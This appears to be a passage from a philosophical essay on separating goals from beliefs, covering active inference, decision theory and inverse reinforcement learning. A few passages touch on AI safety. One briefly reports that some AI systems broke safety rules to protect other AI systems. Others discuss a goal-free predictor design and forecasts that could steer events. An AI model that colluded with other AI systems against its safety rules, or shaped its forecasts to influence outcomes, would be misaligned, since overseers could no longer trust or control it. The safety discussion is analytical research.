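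The first part of the score is expected utility in another form. The logarithm of C for each observation is its reward minus a constant, here 2.13, so this part equals 2.13 minus the expected reward. An agent that used only this part would choose the heater, as an expected-utility maximiser would. An agent that uses the full score chooses the stove, because it would learn more from seeing whether the stove works. If the rewards were 6 and 0, the heater would win easily, with a score of 0.01 against the stove's 0.70 (lower is better), so the balance between comfort and learning depends on the scale of the rewards.

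In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that writers on predictive processing have conflated two theories. In the "optimistic" version, the agent predicts favourable outcomes, and the resulting errors drive it to act. In the "preference" version, the agent scores plans by the formula above. The second kind of agent can believe it is in one state and desire to be in another, so Junker and colleagues count it as Humean. They think defenders of predictive processing must choose between a theory with only one kind of mental state and a theory that can explain all human action.

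Active inference researchers often call C a "prior belief". Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, acknowledge that the mathematics contains no term for desire, but deny that this puts the theory at odds with ordinary explanations by belief and desire. This seems right, because C functions as a desire whatever we call it. Its numbers add up to 1, but that doesn't make it a belief, since the shares of a household's budget also add up to 1 and aren't a forecast. Recent work also distinguishes beliefs from desires in its notation. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, has one term for how likely an observation is in a given state and another for preferred future observations, which it labels "goals".

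### Goals as imaginary evidence

In active inference, the agent's preferences are part of its model of the world. Levine's approach to planning, called control as inference, leaves preferences out of the model and represents the goal as an imaginary observation of "success". Millidge and colleagues describe the active inference model as biased, because it is skewed towards predicting that the agent will get what it prefers, whereas control as inference keeps its model accurate.

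This affects how the two kinds of agent explore. The active inference agent seeks out informative observations because its score includes information gain. The other agent gets only a bonus for varying its actions, so it explores at random. To find the source of the difference, Millidge and colleagues changed active inference so that preferences biased the probability of each observation given the state of the world, rather than its overall probability. The formula then became the one for control as inference when the agent can see the state directly. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) instead started from the theory of optimal control and derived an equivalent of active inference.

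These results make it harder to argue from the mathematics that goals really are predictions. We can write the same goal as a reward, a prior probability or an imaginary piece of evidence, and with suitable adjustments the agent will behave in much the same way. Levine's method writes goals as imaginary evidence, but that doesn't show that wanting something is a kind of observation.

### The dark room

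If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, people should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would ever surprise them. The standard reply from Friston and his colleagues, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), is that this objection misunderstands "surprise". How surprising a situation is depends on the agent's own model, which includes innate expectations, such as not being dehydrated. Most people would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room, though a bat might not, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) points out.

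Suppose the agent in the chilly house could go down to a cellar where it is certain to be cold. Its forecast would be perfect, but the plan's score would be ln (1/0.119), or about 2.13, which is worse than the score of any plan in the table. The agent avoids the cellar because of C, its preferences, and the accuracy of its forecast gives it no reason to stay there.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone equip the dark room with a drip that supplies the right balance of nutrients, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, and call the result the Homeostatic Room. People would still want to leave. A defender of the theory could say that people also predict seeing friends and going on hikes. But an ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation instead, and Sun and Firestone argue that we can tell which predictions count as optimistic for someone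 only by knowing what she desires. They suspect that the theory, which was supposed to do without desires, still includes them under another name.

Evolution can't supply all of the brain's privileged predictions, as the ascetic shows. Kiverstein and colleagues accept this, and point out that thrill-seekers risk their lives for things their bodies don't need. They therefore also count the habits and skills that a person acquires over a lifetime among these predictions. This may well be a good account of where such predictions come from, but as more of them are added, they look increasingly like a list of what the person wants.

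Another reply is that leaving the room increases prediction error for a while but allows better predictions later. Sun and Firestone ask how much later, since a day, a lifetime and the history of the species would give different answers. As counterexamples, they also mention people who replay a favourite song with nothing left to learn from it, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, concludes that the proposed solutions either don't fit the facts or would require impossible amounts of computation. He allows that Friston's more abstract principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true of any organism.

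### Seeking novelty and repeating what works

Demski raised a related objection. Engineers often find that artificial agents learn better with an extra reward for reaching states they can't predict. Evolution might have produced a similar reward, in which case animals would like surprise rather than dislike it. An agent that dislikes surprise may still explore to learn what to avoid, but Demski expects it to explore less. He cited Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's comparison of agents that seek accurate predictions with agents that seek knowledge. As Demski describes them, the first kind eventually tries to shut out everything new, while the second keeps trying new things, which seems more human.

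Worley replied that surprise might be bad in itself while other control systems in the brain expect it and send a good signal when it comes. The information gain in the planning formula is a better answer, because it gives the agent a reason to look for what it doesn't know. But accepting this answer means accepting much of Demski's point. The agent in the chilly house chose the stove over the heater partly because it was less sure what the stove would do, which would be strange if it only wanted its predictions to come true.

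The theory's defenders can point to how repetitive human life is. Friston has noted that people keep returning to a small number of situations, such as getting up and going to work. Demski thinks this is weak evidence, because any agent that has learned what works will repeat it, whatever its goals. A man who eats the same ten dishes may simply like them, and may even rotate them for variety. If he liked familiarity itself, he would turn down a new dish even when he had good reason to think he would enjoy it more.

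### Predictions that evidence cannot change

Klein has also asked why a creature that wants to reduce prediction error wouldn't just change its predictions. A starving person could stop predicting that she eats when hungry. According to the theory, the brain holds some predictions too firmly to revise them. But then it is unclear why we should call them predictions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room is at 17, and nobody thinks it predicted 20. Engineers call the target a *set point*. When a reader suggested that Worley's fixed "predictions" were really set points, Worley was happy to use that term.

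*Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) shows that, in a limiting case, one active inference controller is the same as a standard industrial design, the PI controller. A PI controller responds to the present error and to the total error accumulated over time, and it makes no predictions. To understand what a system does by reducing error, we also need to know what the error is measured against. Reducing the error is learning if the brain compares its signals with a forecast, and pursuing a goal if it compares them with a target, which could be anything.

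In a 2020 paper that Junker and colleagues discuss, Klein presented this as a dilemma. Suppose a thirsty woman looks for water because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If ordinary evidence could revise this prediction, she would learn from a long walk without water not to expect a drink, and she would stop looking for one. So the prediction has to resist evidence, but it also has to change at once if she learns that the tap water is contaminated. The prediction could include exceptions, such as "unless the water is contaminated", but the list of exceptions would never end. On a Humean account, she stops wanting to drink the tap water when she learns it is contaminated, and her other beliefs about taps stay the same.

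The philosopher Andy Clark replies that the brain keeps adjusting the precision of its predictions to suit the situation. The woman's prediction that she will drink from the tap could therefore stop controlling what she does, without needing a list of exceptions. Something must still determine when precision changes. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that feelings do this, because they register how well or badly things are going for the body and for the person's way of life. That mechanism is plausible, but a state that responds to how good things are for her, and changes what she does accordingly, already plays much of the role of a desire.

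### Expecting one thing and wanting another

Yon and colleagues argue that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. To reach for a mug, the brain would have to predict that the hand is already holding it and disregard signals that it isn't. But people can follow their own movements closely enough to notice and correct a disturbance halfway through a reach. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speakers, who monitor what they are saying while they say it. Klein mentions the more general worry that people would have to hallucinate their goals to act on them.

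Yon and colleagues accept that the brain may use a single kind of state at some levels of processing, and claim only that some levels must distinguish beliefs from desires. They also cite clinical evidence that people with addictions can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel an urge to do things they believe will have no effect. The addiction evidence is less direct than it looks, because someone who wants a drug without expecting to enjoy it can still have an ordinary belief about what the drug will do.

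Sun and Firestone give a simpler case. A woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions worked like goals, hers would lead her to drink more, and friends who heard it would buy her drinks to make it come true. A defender of the view that goals are predictions could say that she doesn't really predict this, or that she predicts she will either drink too much or prevent it. Neither reply helps much with someone who expects a stock-market crash but has no wish to cause one.

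An agent with separate forecasts and preferences can handle this case. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 0.8 chance of drinking too much with a full wallet and a 0.3 chance with little cash, while her preferences give this outcome a probability of only 0.1. By the formula we used for the house, taking the full wallet scores 1.36 and taking little cash scores 0.15, so she leaves most of her money at home. Demski asks why people distinguish goals from beliefs, and the case suggests that anyone who couldn't tell them apart would be unable to prevent what she expected and feared.

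### Goal-models

Ngo borrows predictive processing's idea that a goal is a model, but his main criticism is of utility functions. He calls them "global but shallow" because they score every possible state of the world, but the usual examples depend on a few simple features, such as how many goods people consume. A goal-model is "local but deep", meaning that it gives a detailed picture of how someone wants things to be and is most useful when things are already fairly close to that picture.

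Ngo's example is an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. She has a sense of how the parts should fit together, but she may be unable to score a given design or say whether she would swap a 60 per cent chance of one cathedral for a 40 per cent chance of another. She keeps changing the design to bring it closer to her ideal. He compares this to a rocket fixed on a target, which corrects its course when it drifts without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

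Steering of this kind works less well for distant goals. A school student who wants to run a large company can't simply correct her course towards it, and first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed. Ngo suggests that even these choices come from a kind of steering, in which people try to maintain an identity, such as "I'm successful", by choosing plans that fit it and avoiding evidence against it. If this is right, identities are the best candidates for states that are both predictions and goals. Combining the two also has a drawback, since a person who avoids the evidence that her business is failing will be slow to save it.

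A utility function can depend on how a cathedral's arches meet its columns, so Ngo's complaint is mostly about how minds work out what to do. One commenter compared a goal-model to a computer program and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. The two may agree on every case, but the program also shows why each answer is right. Those reasons matter when a person discovers that something she valued doesn't exist. If a nun loses her faith, a table that ranks lives by how well they serve God is no use to her, but an understanding of why that service mattered may lead her to serve people instead.

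Goal-models are poorly suited to decisions that involve chance. To decide whether to book her room, Maria has to compare a small certain cost with a possible larger loss, and she can't do that by moving towards a picture of a good meeting. The architect faces the same problem if a daring roof has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing. Ngo calls his idea inchoate and doesn't present it as a way to eliminate the distinction between goals and beliefs. He defines a goal-model as representing how someone wants the world to be, in contrast to a world-model, which represents how she thinks it is.

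### A chat model's refusals

Language models raise this question in practice. A model trained only to predict text seems to have few goals of its own, and will continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one. Its developers then reward some replies more than others until it behaves like a helpful assistant, which may include refusing to discuss certain subjects, such as suicide. We could say either that the model wants the assistant to avoid the subject, or that it very firmly expects the assistant never to discuss it and writes what it expects the assistant to write.

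On the picture with one adjustable parameter, these are two descriptions of the same thing. The model acts by producing the text it predicts, so a prediction that nothing can shift will always come true. But the two could differ, as the drinker's forecast and her wishes do. Suppose we give the model records of other assistants, some of which did discuss the forbidden subject, and ask how likely the next one is to do so. A model that refuses only because it firmly believes that assistants refuse should underestimate that likelihood. If its estimate is accurate and it still refuses to discuss the subject, something other than its forecast about assistants makes it refuse.

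A defender of the expectation reading could answer that the firm expectation is only about the model's own character. We could then show the model a conversation in which that character has already begun to comply. An expectation should weaken, because the character has acted differently than expected, whereas a goal might lead the model to stop and change the subject. This test isn't conclusive either, since the model may have learned that its character sometimes begins to comply and then stops.

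### A predictor without goals

If a firm prediction were enough to make a goal, any confident forecaster would have goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are trying to build a forecaster without them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. Bengio and his colleagues worry that today's language models acquire goals nobody specified, partly by imitating the drives people express in writing and partly because developers reward answers that people like. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems.

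The proposed Scientist AI Predictor estimates the probability that statements are true. The first of its two main design requirements is that its training data must separate facts from what people say. For example, the data records "Red is the best color" as something a certain person said. The Predictor is trained to explain such remarks, including expressions of desire, and not to continue them. When someone has made a factual claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true.

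The second requirement is "consequence-invariance". Training may depend on the fixed data and the system's starting assumptions, but never on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. In terms of the handshake robot, the Predictor revises its predictions and never learns to push. Separate code around the Predictor handles any pursuit of goals. For example, that code might generate a proposal to install a software patch and query the Predictor for the probable consequences. The code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

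A predictor could still affect the world through its answers. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, worried customers may cause one, so a system could improve its record by making forecasts that cause what they predict. This would be active inference carried out through forecasts instead of bodily movement. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor would learn to do this only if its training favoured it. They therefore forbid developers even to choose between versions of the system based on their accuracy after release. This removes the reward for influencing events, though a published forecast might still happen to cause what it predicts.

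They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Among all possible Predictors with about the same training error, some share would be dangerous. The chance is at most the largest such share at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase it. As a hypothetical example, if the share were never above one in a million and training could increase it at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They don't measure either quantity, but they argue that the share is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate many risks in a coordinated way, which a randomly chosen Predictor would hardly ever do. They also argue that training wouldn't increase the share much because nothing in it rewards harmful results.

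Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a proof. The first assumes that training starts from a system with no particular leanings, so it would be harder to make for a Predictor that began as an ordinary language model, which already imitates human drives. The theorem also assumes that nobody has slanted the data or the starting assumptions. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several Predictors interacting or the safety of agents that people build around one. The whole design also depends on separating facts from what people say. Bengio and colleagues specify what a program for doing this must achieve, but they haven't yet supplied one.

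## Whether choices alone reveal what an agent wants and believes

The people who build a system may know whether they designed it to predict or to pursue a goal, but everyone else has to infer this from what it does. A single choice can fit several combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose a homeowner pays 1 for sandbags that will keep a flood out of her cellar. If she thinks the chance of a flood is 0.2 and a flood would cost her 10, she expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 without them. If she thinks the chance is 0.5 and the cost is only 4, she expects to lose 0.5 × 4 = 2. In both cases she would buy the sandbags at any price below 2. Offering her different prices would therefore reveal the product of the probability and the loss, but not either number by itself.

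A side bet can separate the two cases. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if there is a flood and nothing otherwise. She should pay up to 0.2 for it in the first case and up to 0.5 in the second. Dividing 2 by her credence then gives the size of her loss.

### Money that matters more in a flood

The side bet reveals her credence only if money is worth the same to her whether or not there is a flood. Suppose her credence is 0.2 and her loss is 10, but a flood would also close her shop and leave her so short of cash that money would matter four times as much to her. The ticket is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to her. One unit of money, given up before she knows whether there will be a flood, is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 to her, so she will pay at most 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5 for the ticket. An onlooker who assumes that money has a constant value will conclude that her credence is 0.5. Since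 she will pay at most 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 for the sandbags, he will also conclude that her loss from a flood would be 2.5. He is wrong about both numbers, and no further bet on the flood would reveal the mistake.

Economists call a utility of this kind state-dependent. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how it makes beliefs hard to infer from bets, using an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a trader thinks it equally likely that a dollar will be worth 100 yen or 150 yen next month, and dollars are equally useful to her in both cases. She will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100. But a yen buys more dollars at that rate, so if she pays and collects in yen next month, she will pay up to 0.6 yen for a ticket that pays 1 yen at the same rate. An onlooker would infer a credence of 0.5 from her bets in dollars and 0.6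 from her bets in yen. To tell which is right, the onlooker must know which currency keeps its value for her, and that depends on what she wants.

Bankers deliberately use numbers like the homeowner's 0.5, which they call risk-neutral probabilities, to set prices. Each one combines how likely an event is with how much money would matter if it happened, so a banker who only wanted to know how likely a flood was would need other evidence.

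### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Perhaps a large enough set of choices would determine a person's credences and utilities, even though a few bets can't. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems that seem to show this. Suppose a person's preferences meet certain conditions, for example that she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. Then there are credences and utilities that give one option a higher expected utility than another exactly when she prefers it. In Leonard Savage's version of the theorem, the credences are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But Savage assumes that utilities don't depend on the state of the world, which excludes cases like the homeowner's.

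Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that even where a representation theorem applies, it doesn't reveal what is in the person's mind. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, exchanges his credences and utilities for Moriarty's but keeps his own preferences. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

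Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000 by replacing each credence p with a degree of belief equal to 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and changing the rule for choosing to match. For the woman with the umbrella, a credence of 0.4 in rain becomes 4.6, and a credence of 0.6 in a dry day becomes 6.4. The new rule subtracts 1 from each degree before multiplying by the utilities, so taking the umbrella scores 3.6 × 8 + 5.4 × 8 = 72, and leaving it scores 5.4 × 10 = 54. She still takes the umbrella, as she did when the scores were 8 and 6. But her new degrees of belief aren't probabilities, because they add up to 11 and certainty is 10.

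These could be described as the same beliefs on different scales, just as 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. That seems partly right, because both scales put her beliefs in the same order of confidence. But even then, her choices didn't determine the scale.

An interpretationist would resist the story about Holmes. According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to say and do things that those beliefs and desires make sense of. On this view, Holmes can't acquire Moriarty's mind and go on behaving like Holmes. The drawback is that if two sets of beliefs and desires explain everything the homeowner says and does equally well, there is no fact about which set she has.

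Meacham and Weisberg think that preferences can't determine beliefs, because beliefs are connected to too much else. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Their choice reflects disgust, but an observer who explained it only by credences and utilities might conclude that they believe cockroaches are dangerous.

People also break the rules of expected utility. Many would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, though they would save $10 either way. A theorist can always invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps by adding a love of bargains. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it is just whatever remains of the preference after subtracting belief. Utility is then no longer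 what the person wants in the ordinary sense.

### A traveller at a fork

Zynda's change of scale preserves the order of a person's beliefs, but another change, known as Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, does not. It is named after Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Lewis used, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's theory, a person assigns a credence and a desirability to every event, including her own acts.

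Demski illustrates the rotation with a traveller who can take a left or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (value −1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (value 0.5) and the left path to a swamp (value −0.5). Each of the four combinations of path and world has a probability of 1/4. The left path is therefore worth 0.25 on average and the right path −0.25, so she goes left.

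Now draw each combination as an arrow on graph paper. The arrow goes across by its probability P and up by P × V, where V is its value, so V is the arrow's slope. To find the arrow for taking the left path, add the two arrows for the left path in each world. If we turn every arrow anticlockwise by 30 degrees, the slopes change but stay in the same order, as long as no arrow turns past the vertical. The new numbers are:

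new P = 0.87 × P − 0.5 × PV

new PV = 0.5 × P + 0.87 × PV

For the left path in Left World, both numbers start at 0.25. They become about 0.09 and 0.34, which gives a slope of 3.73. Dividing all the new numbers by 0.87 makes the probabilities add up to 1 again without changing the slopes.

| Path and world | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
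| Left path, Left World (golden city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

After the rotation, the left path is worth 0.97 and the right path 0.29, so she still goes left. The difference in value between the two paths grows from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. The two worlds are still equally likely overall, but the probability that she is in Left World falls from 0.5 to about 0.25 if she goes left and rises to 0.69 if she goes right.

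On the first description, she thinks her choice of path has nothing to do with which world she is in. On the second, she thinks going left is a sign that she is in Right World, and goes left anyway because the golden city would be so wonderful. Learning doesn't help us tell the two descriptions apart either, because if she gets some news and we update both sets of probabilities by the usual rule, the same acts will still be best under both.

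One way to rule out the second description is to suppose that her utilities have no upper or lower limit. The rotation would turn any arrow with a slope above about 1.73 past the vertical, giving its event a negative probability. If utilities are unlimited, every rotation gives some event a negative probability, so only the original probabilities are left. However, unlimited utilities would also mean that a tiny chance of something good enough could outweigh everything else in a person's life, and few people seem to choose that way.

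The other way is to add information about confidence. James Joyce showed in 1999 that the probabilities in Jeffrey's theory become unique if we start with two rankings, one of what the person prefers and one of what she is more confident in. The traveller is as confident of going left in Left World as of going left in Right World. This agrees with the first description and contradicts the second, which gives those events probabilities of 0.11 and 0.32. But a ranking of confidence is already information about her beliefs, and an onlooker would have to get it from something other than her choice of path.

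One objection is that the rotated numbers are not really probabilities. They obey the same arithmetic, but a credence should also be an accurate forecast. If a thousand travellers like her went left and half of them found the golden city, a forecast of 0.25 would have been poor. The rotated numbers also depend on her tastes. If she came to care less about wealth, so that the city's value fell from 1 to 0.8, the same rotation would raise the probability of going left in Left World from 0.11 to 0.13, though she had learned nothing about the roads. Levine's uncorrected planner had a similar fault, since its forecasts changed with its goals. The objection seems sound to me, but it relies on what credences are for, because the traveller's choices alone don't support either description over the other.

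### Planners and rewards

The examples of the traveller and the homeowner assume that people choose what is best given their own goals and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything else that affects what the agent does, such as its biases and false beliefs.

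Even if an observer knew what an agent would do in every situation, that behaviour alone wouldn't reveal the agent's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they show that this doesn't help. Consider three odd descriptions of the woman who takes her umbrella when it looks like rain:

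- She wants nothing, and her planner simply makes her do what she does.
- At each moment she wants only to perform the very act she performs, and her planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- At each moment she wants only to avoid that act, and her planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these descriptions adds only a few lines to a program that reproduces her behaviour. A sensible description must reproduce her behaviour too, so it can't be much shorter than they are. We also can't use simplicity to choose between the sensible description and its exact opposite, in which she loves getting wet and always picks the option that is worst by her own standards. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

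Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue, as a conjecture, that the sensible description is probably much longer than the odd ones, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how much those people wanted chocolate would have to correct for the effect of the digits by the right amount. Their other results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible description was one character long.

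This is less worrying if we can rule out some of the descriptions. Some theories define desire by what it disposes people to do. On these theories, a state that reliably leads someone to stay dry isn't a goal of getting wet, so we can reject the reversed description, that the person wants to get wet, without further observation. But this relies on an assumption about what goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and their main claim is that observers need them.

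The definition is less helpful with a dieter who eats a slice of cake. He may have wanted the cake more than he wanted to lose weight, or given in to an impulse against his real preference. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in judging such cases, and infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. The agreement has limits, since a 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

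### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Artificial intelligence researchers call inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume a particular planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains ambiguous about the rewards when the observer has unlimited data and knows both the planner and how the environment works.

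An agent's choices may not show whether it cares about a subgoal or only passes through it on the way to something else. Suppose a woman walks to her office by way of the station, and only reaching the office has value to her, worth 10. Her behaviour would be the same if arriving at the station were worth 4, leaving it −4, and reaching the office still 10. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the trip's total value is 10 in both cases, since 4 − 4 + 10 = 10.

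Another ambiguity concerns acts with uncertain results. The button from the earlier example delivers juice 80 per cent of the time. If juice is worth 10 and an empty cup is worth nothing, pressing is worth 8. It is also worth 8 if juice is worth 5 and an empty cup is worth 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. But if the button starts to fail and delivers juice only 20 per cent of the time, pressing is worth 2 with the first set of values and 17 with the second.

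Skalse and colleagues prove that, after the odds change, an observer with this kind of data can be wrong by any amount about what an act is worth. Their proof allows an outcome's value to depend on which act produced it. An observer who assumes that juice is worth the same whichever button delivers it could learn its value by watching the agent use another button.

An agent's mistakes can make its preferences easier to infer. A person who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one she prefers. But suppose she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the options are close in value. On the usual model, she picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by 3, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often she makes mistakes. This works only if the model of her mistakes is right, and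 Skalse and colleagues caution that real people rarely fit such models perfectly.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that estimated drivers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Suggesting a route a driver will like doesn't require knowing whether she avoids a hill because she dislikes climbing or because she overestimates how steep it is. That distinction would matter for predicting how she would respond to a sign giving the true gradient.

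### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the field

Economists want to infer people's beliefs as well as their preferences from their choices. This is hard because there can be far more unknowns than the choices can determine. If a person faces 10 situations with 3 possible acts in each, the frequencies of her choices supply 20 independent numbers. In their survey of economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in her rewards, her beliefs about what each act leads to and her discount for later rewards.

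One solution is to study people whose goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2025 on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game. Given that goal, where they serve reveals how likely they think each kind of serve is to win. The inference still needs assumptions about the form of these beliefs.

Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. For the homeowner, they would look up how often her street floods. If the recorded frequency is 0.2, they will infer that a flood would cost her 10. But if she wrongly believes the risk is 0.5, a flood would cost her only 4, and they will have mistaken a false belief for a strong fear. The assumption is therefore least useful for finding out whether someone is mistaken.

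Varied situations help too. Rawat and Rust report a proof that observing an agent in two environments that work differently enough reveals its rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agent's planner and beliefs are known, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Varying the situation still removes the ambiguity about the juice, since an agent that pressed the failing button as eagerly as before would show that it doesn't mind an empty cup.

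An agent's behaviour may also change because it is still learning. Someone new to a city may take a long route to work for weeks, and an observer who assumed she knew the streets would think she enjoyed the walk. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches such a learner and tries to infer the reward it is learning to pursue. They consider learners whose mistakes become negligible on average over time, and learners who settle into choosing better options more often. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

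Observers can also look at how a person reaches a decision, for example by noting what she looks up first. Suppose the homeowner could find out for certain whether a flood was coming before she bought the sandbags. She would then pay 1 for them only if it was. The information saves her 0.8 on average if her credence is 0.2, and 0.5 if her credence is 0.5. She will therefore go to more trouble to check if she fears an unlikely disaster than if she expects a minor one, so an observer can distinguish the two cases we started with without a side bet. But if money would matter four times as much to her in a flood, she would pay at most 0.5 for the information even though her credence is 0.2. An observer who measured her interest by what she would pay would then make the same mistake as before.

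### A student looking for lunch

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how people infer an agent's beliefs and desires together when they can see what the agent has seen. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, which could be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

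Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though that truck never appears in the animation. They could infer this because walking takes effort. He wouldn't have walked past the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better, and he turned back at the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't what he had hoped for.

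Baker and colleagues built a computer model that makes such inferences by running a planner backwards. The planner is a POMDP, which represents beliefs and rewards separately, as in Maria's problem. The model starts with many possible combinations of initial beliefs and desires and calculates how likely each is to produce the student's path, given what he can see at each step. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable combinations.

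In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he initially believed about the hidden spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of their model and three rival models. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
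|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple cues from the student's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving beliefs out of the model also made it worse at predicting judgements about desires. If the student knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building and didn't want it, his walk would make no sense. The last model predicted ratings of beliefs about as well as the full one, which weakens the case that people must reason about planning to judge what someone believes. But it had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and it was the worst at predicting judgements about desires.

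In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the three food carts, but they knew the student's order of preference and had to infer the carts' locations from his path. The full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the cues and 0.63 and 0.46 for the other two. Once people know what someone wants, they can apparently use his behaviour to learn about the world as well as about his beliefs.

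These experiments are evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, not about whether they are right to, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no beliefs or desires. The model also assumes that the student usually does what is best given his beliefs, which is the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* says that the model has succeeded at least in restricted settings, with few possible beliefs and desires.

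The homeowner's problem remains even here. Suppose the student values Korean food at 6, and walking around the building and coming back each subtract 1. If he values Mexican food at 10, the walk is worthwhile when his credence that the Mexican truck is there is above 0.4. If he values it at 15, a credence above 0.2 is enough. His path shows that he wants Mexican food most, but it doesn't show whether he likes it very much or likes it less but had more hope of finding it. It would help to know that he had just watched a Mexican truck drive towards the hidden spot, because we would then have a reason other than his path to think he was hopeful.

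### Giving a language model a false belief

The most direct way to separate goals from beliefs is to change one of them and see what the agent does. Researchers changed a goal in the devaluation experiments with rats, and they can change a belief in a language model.

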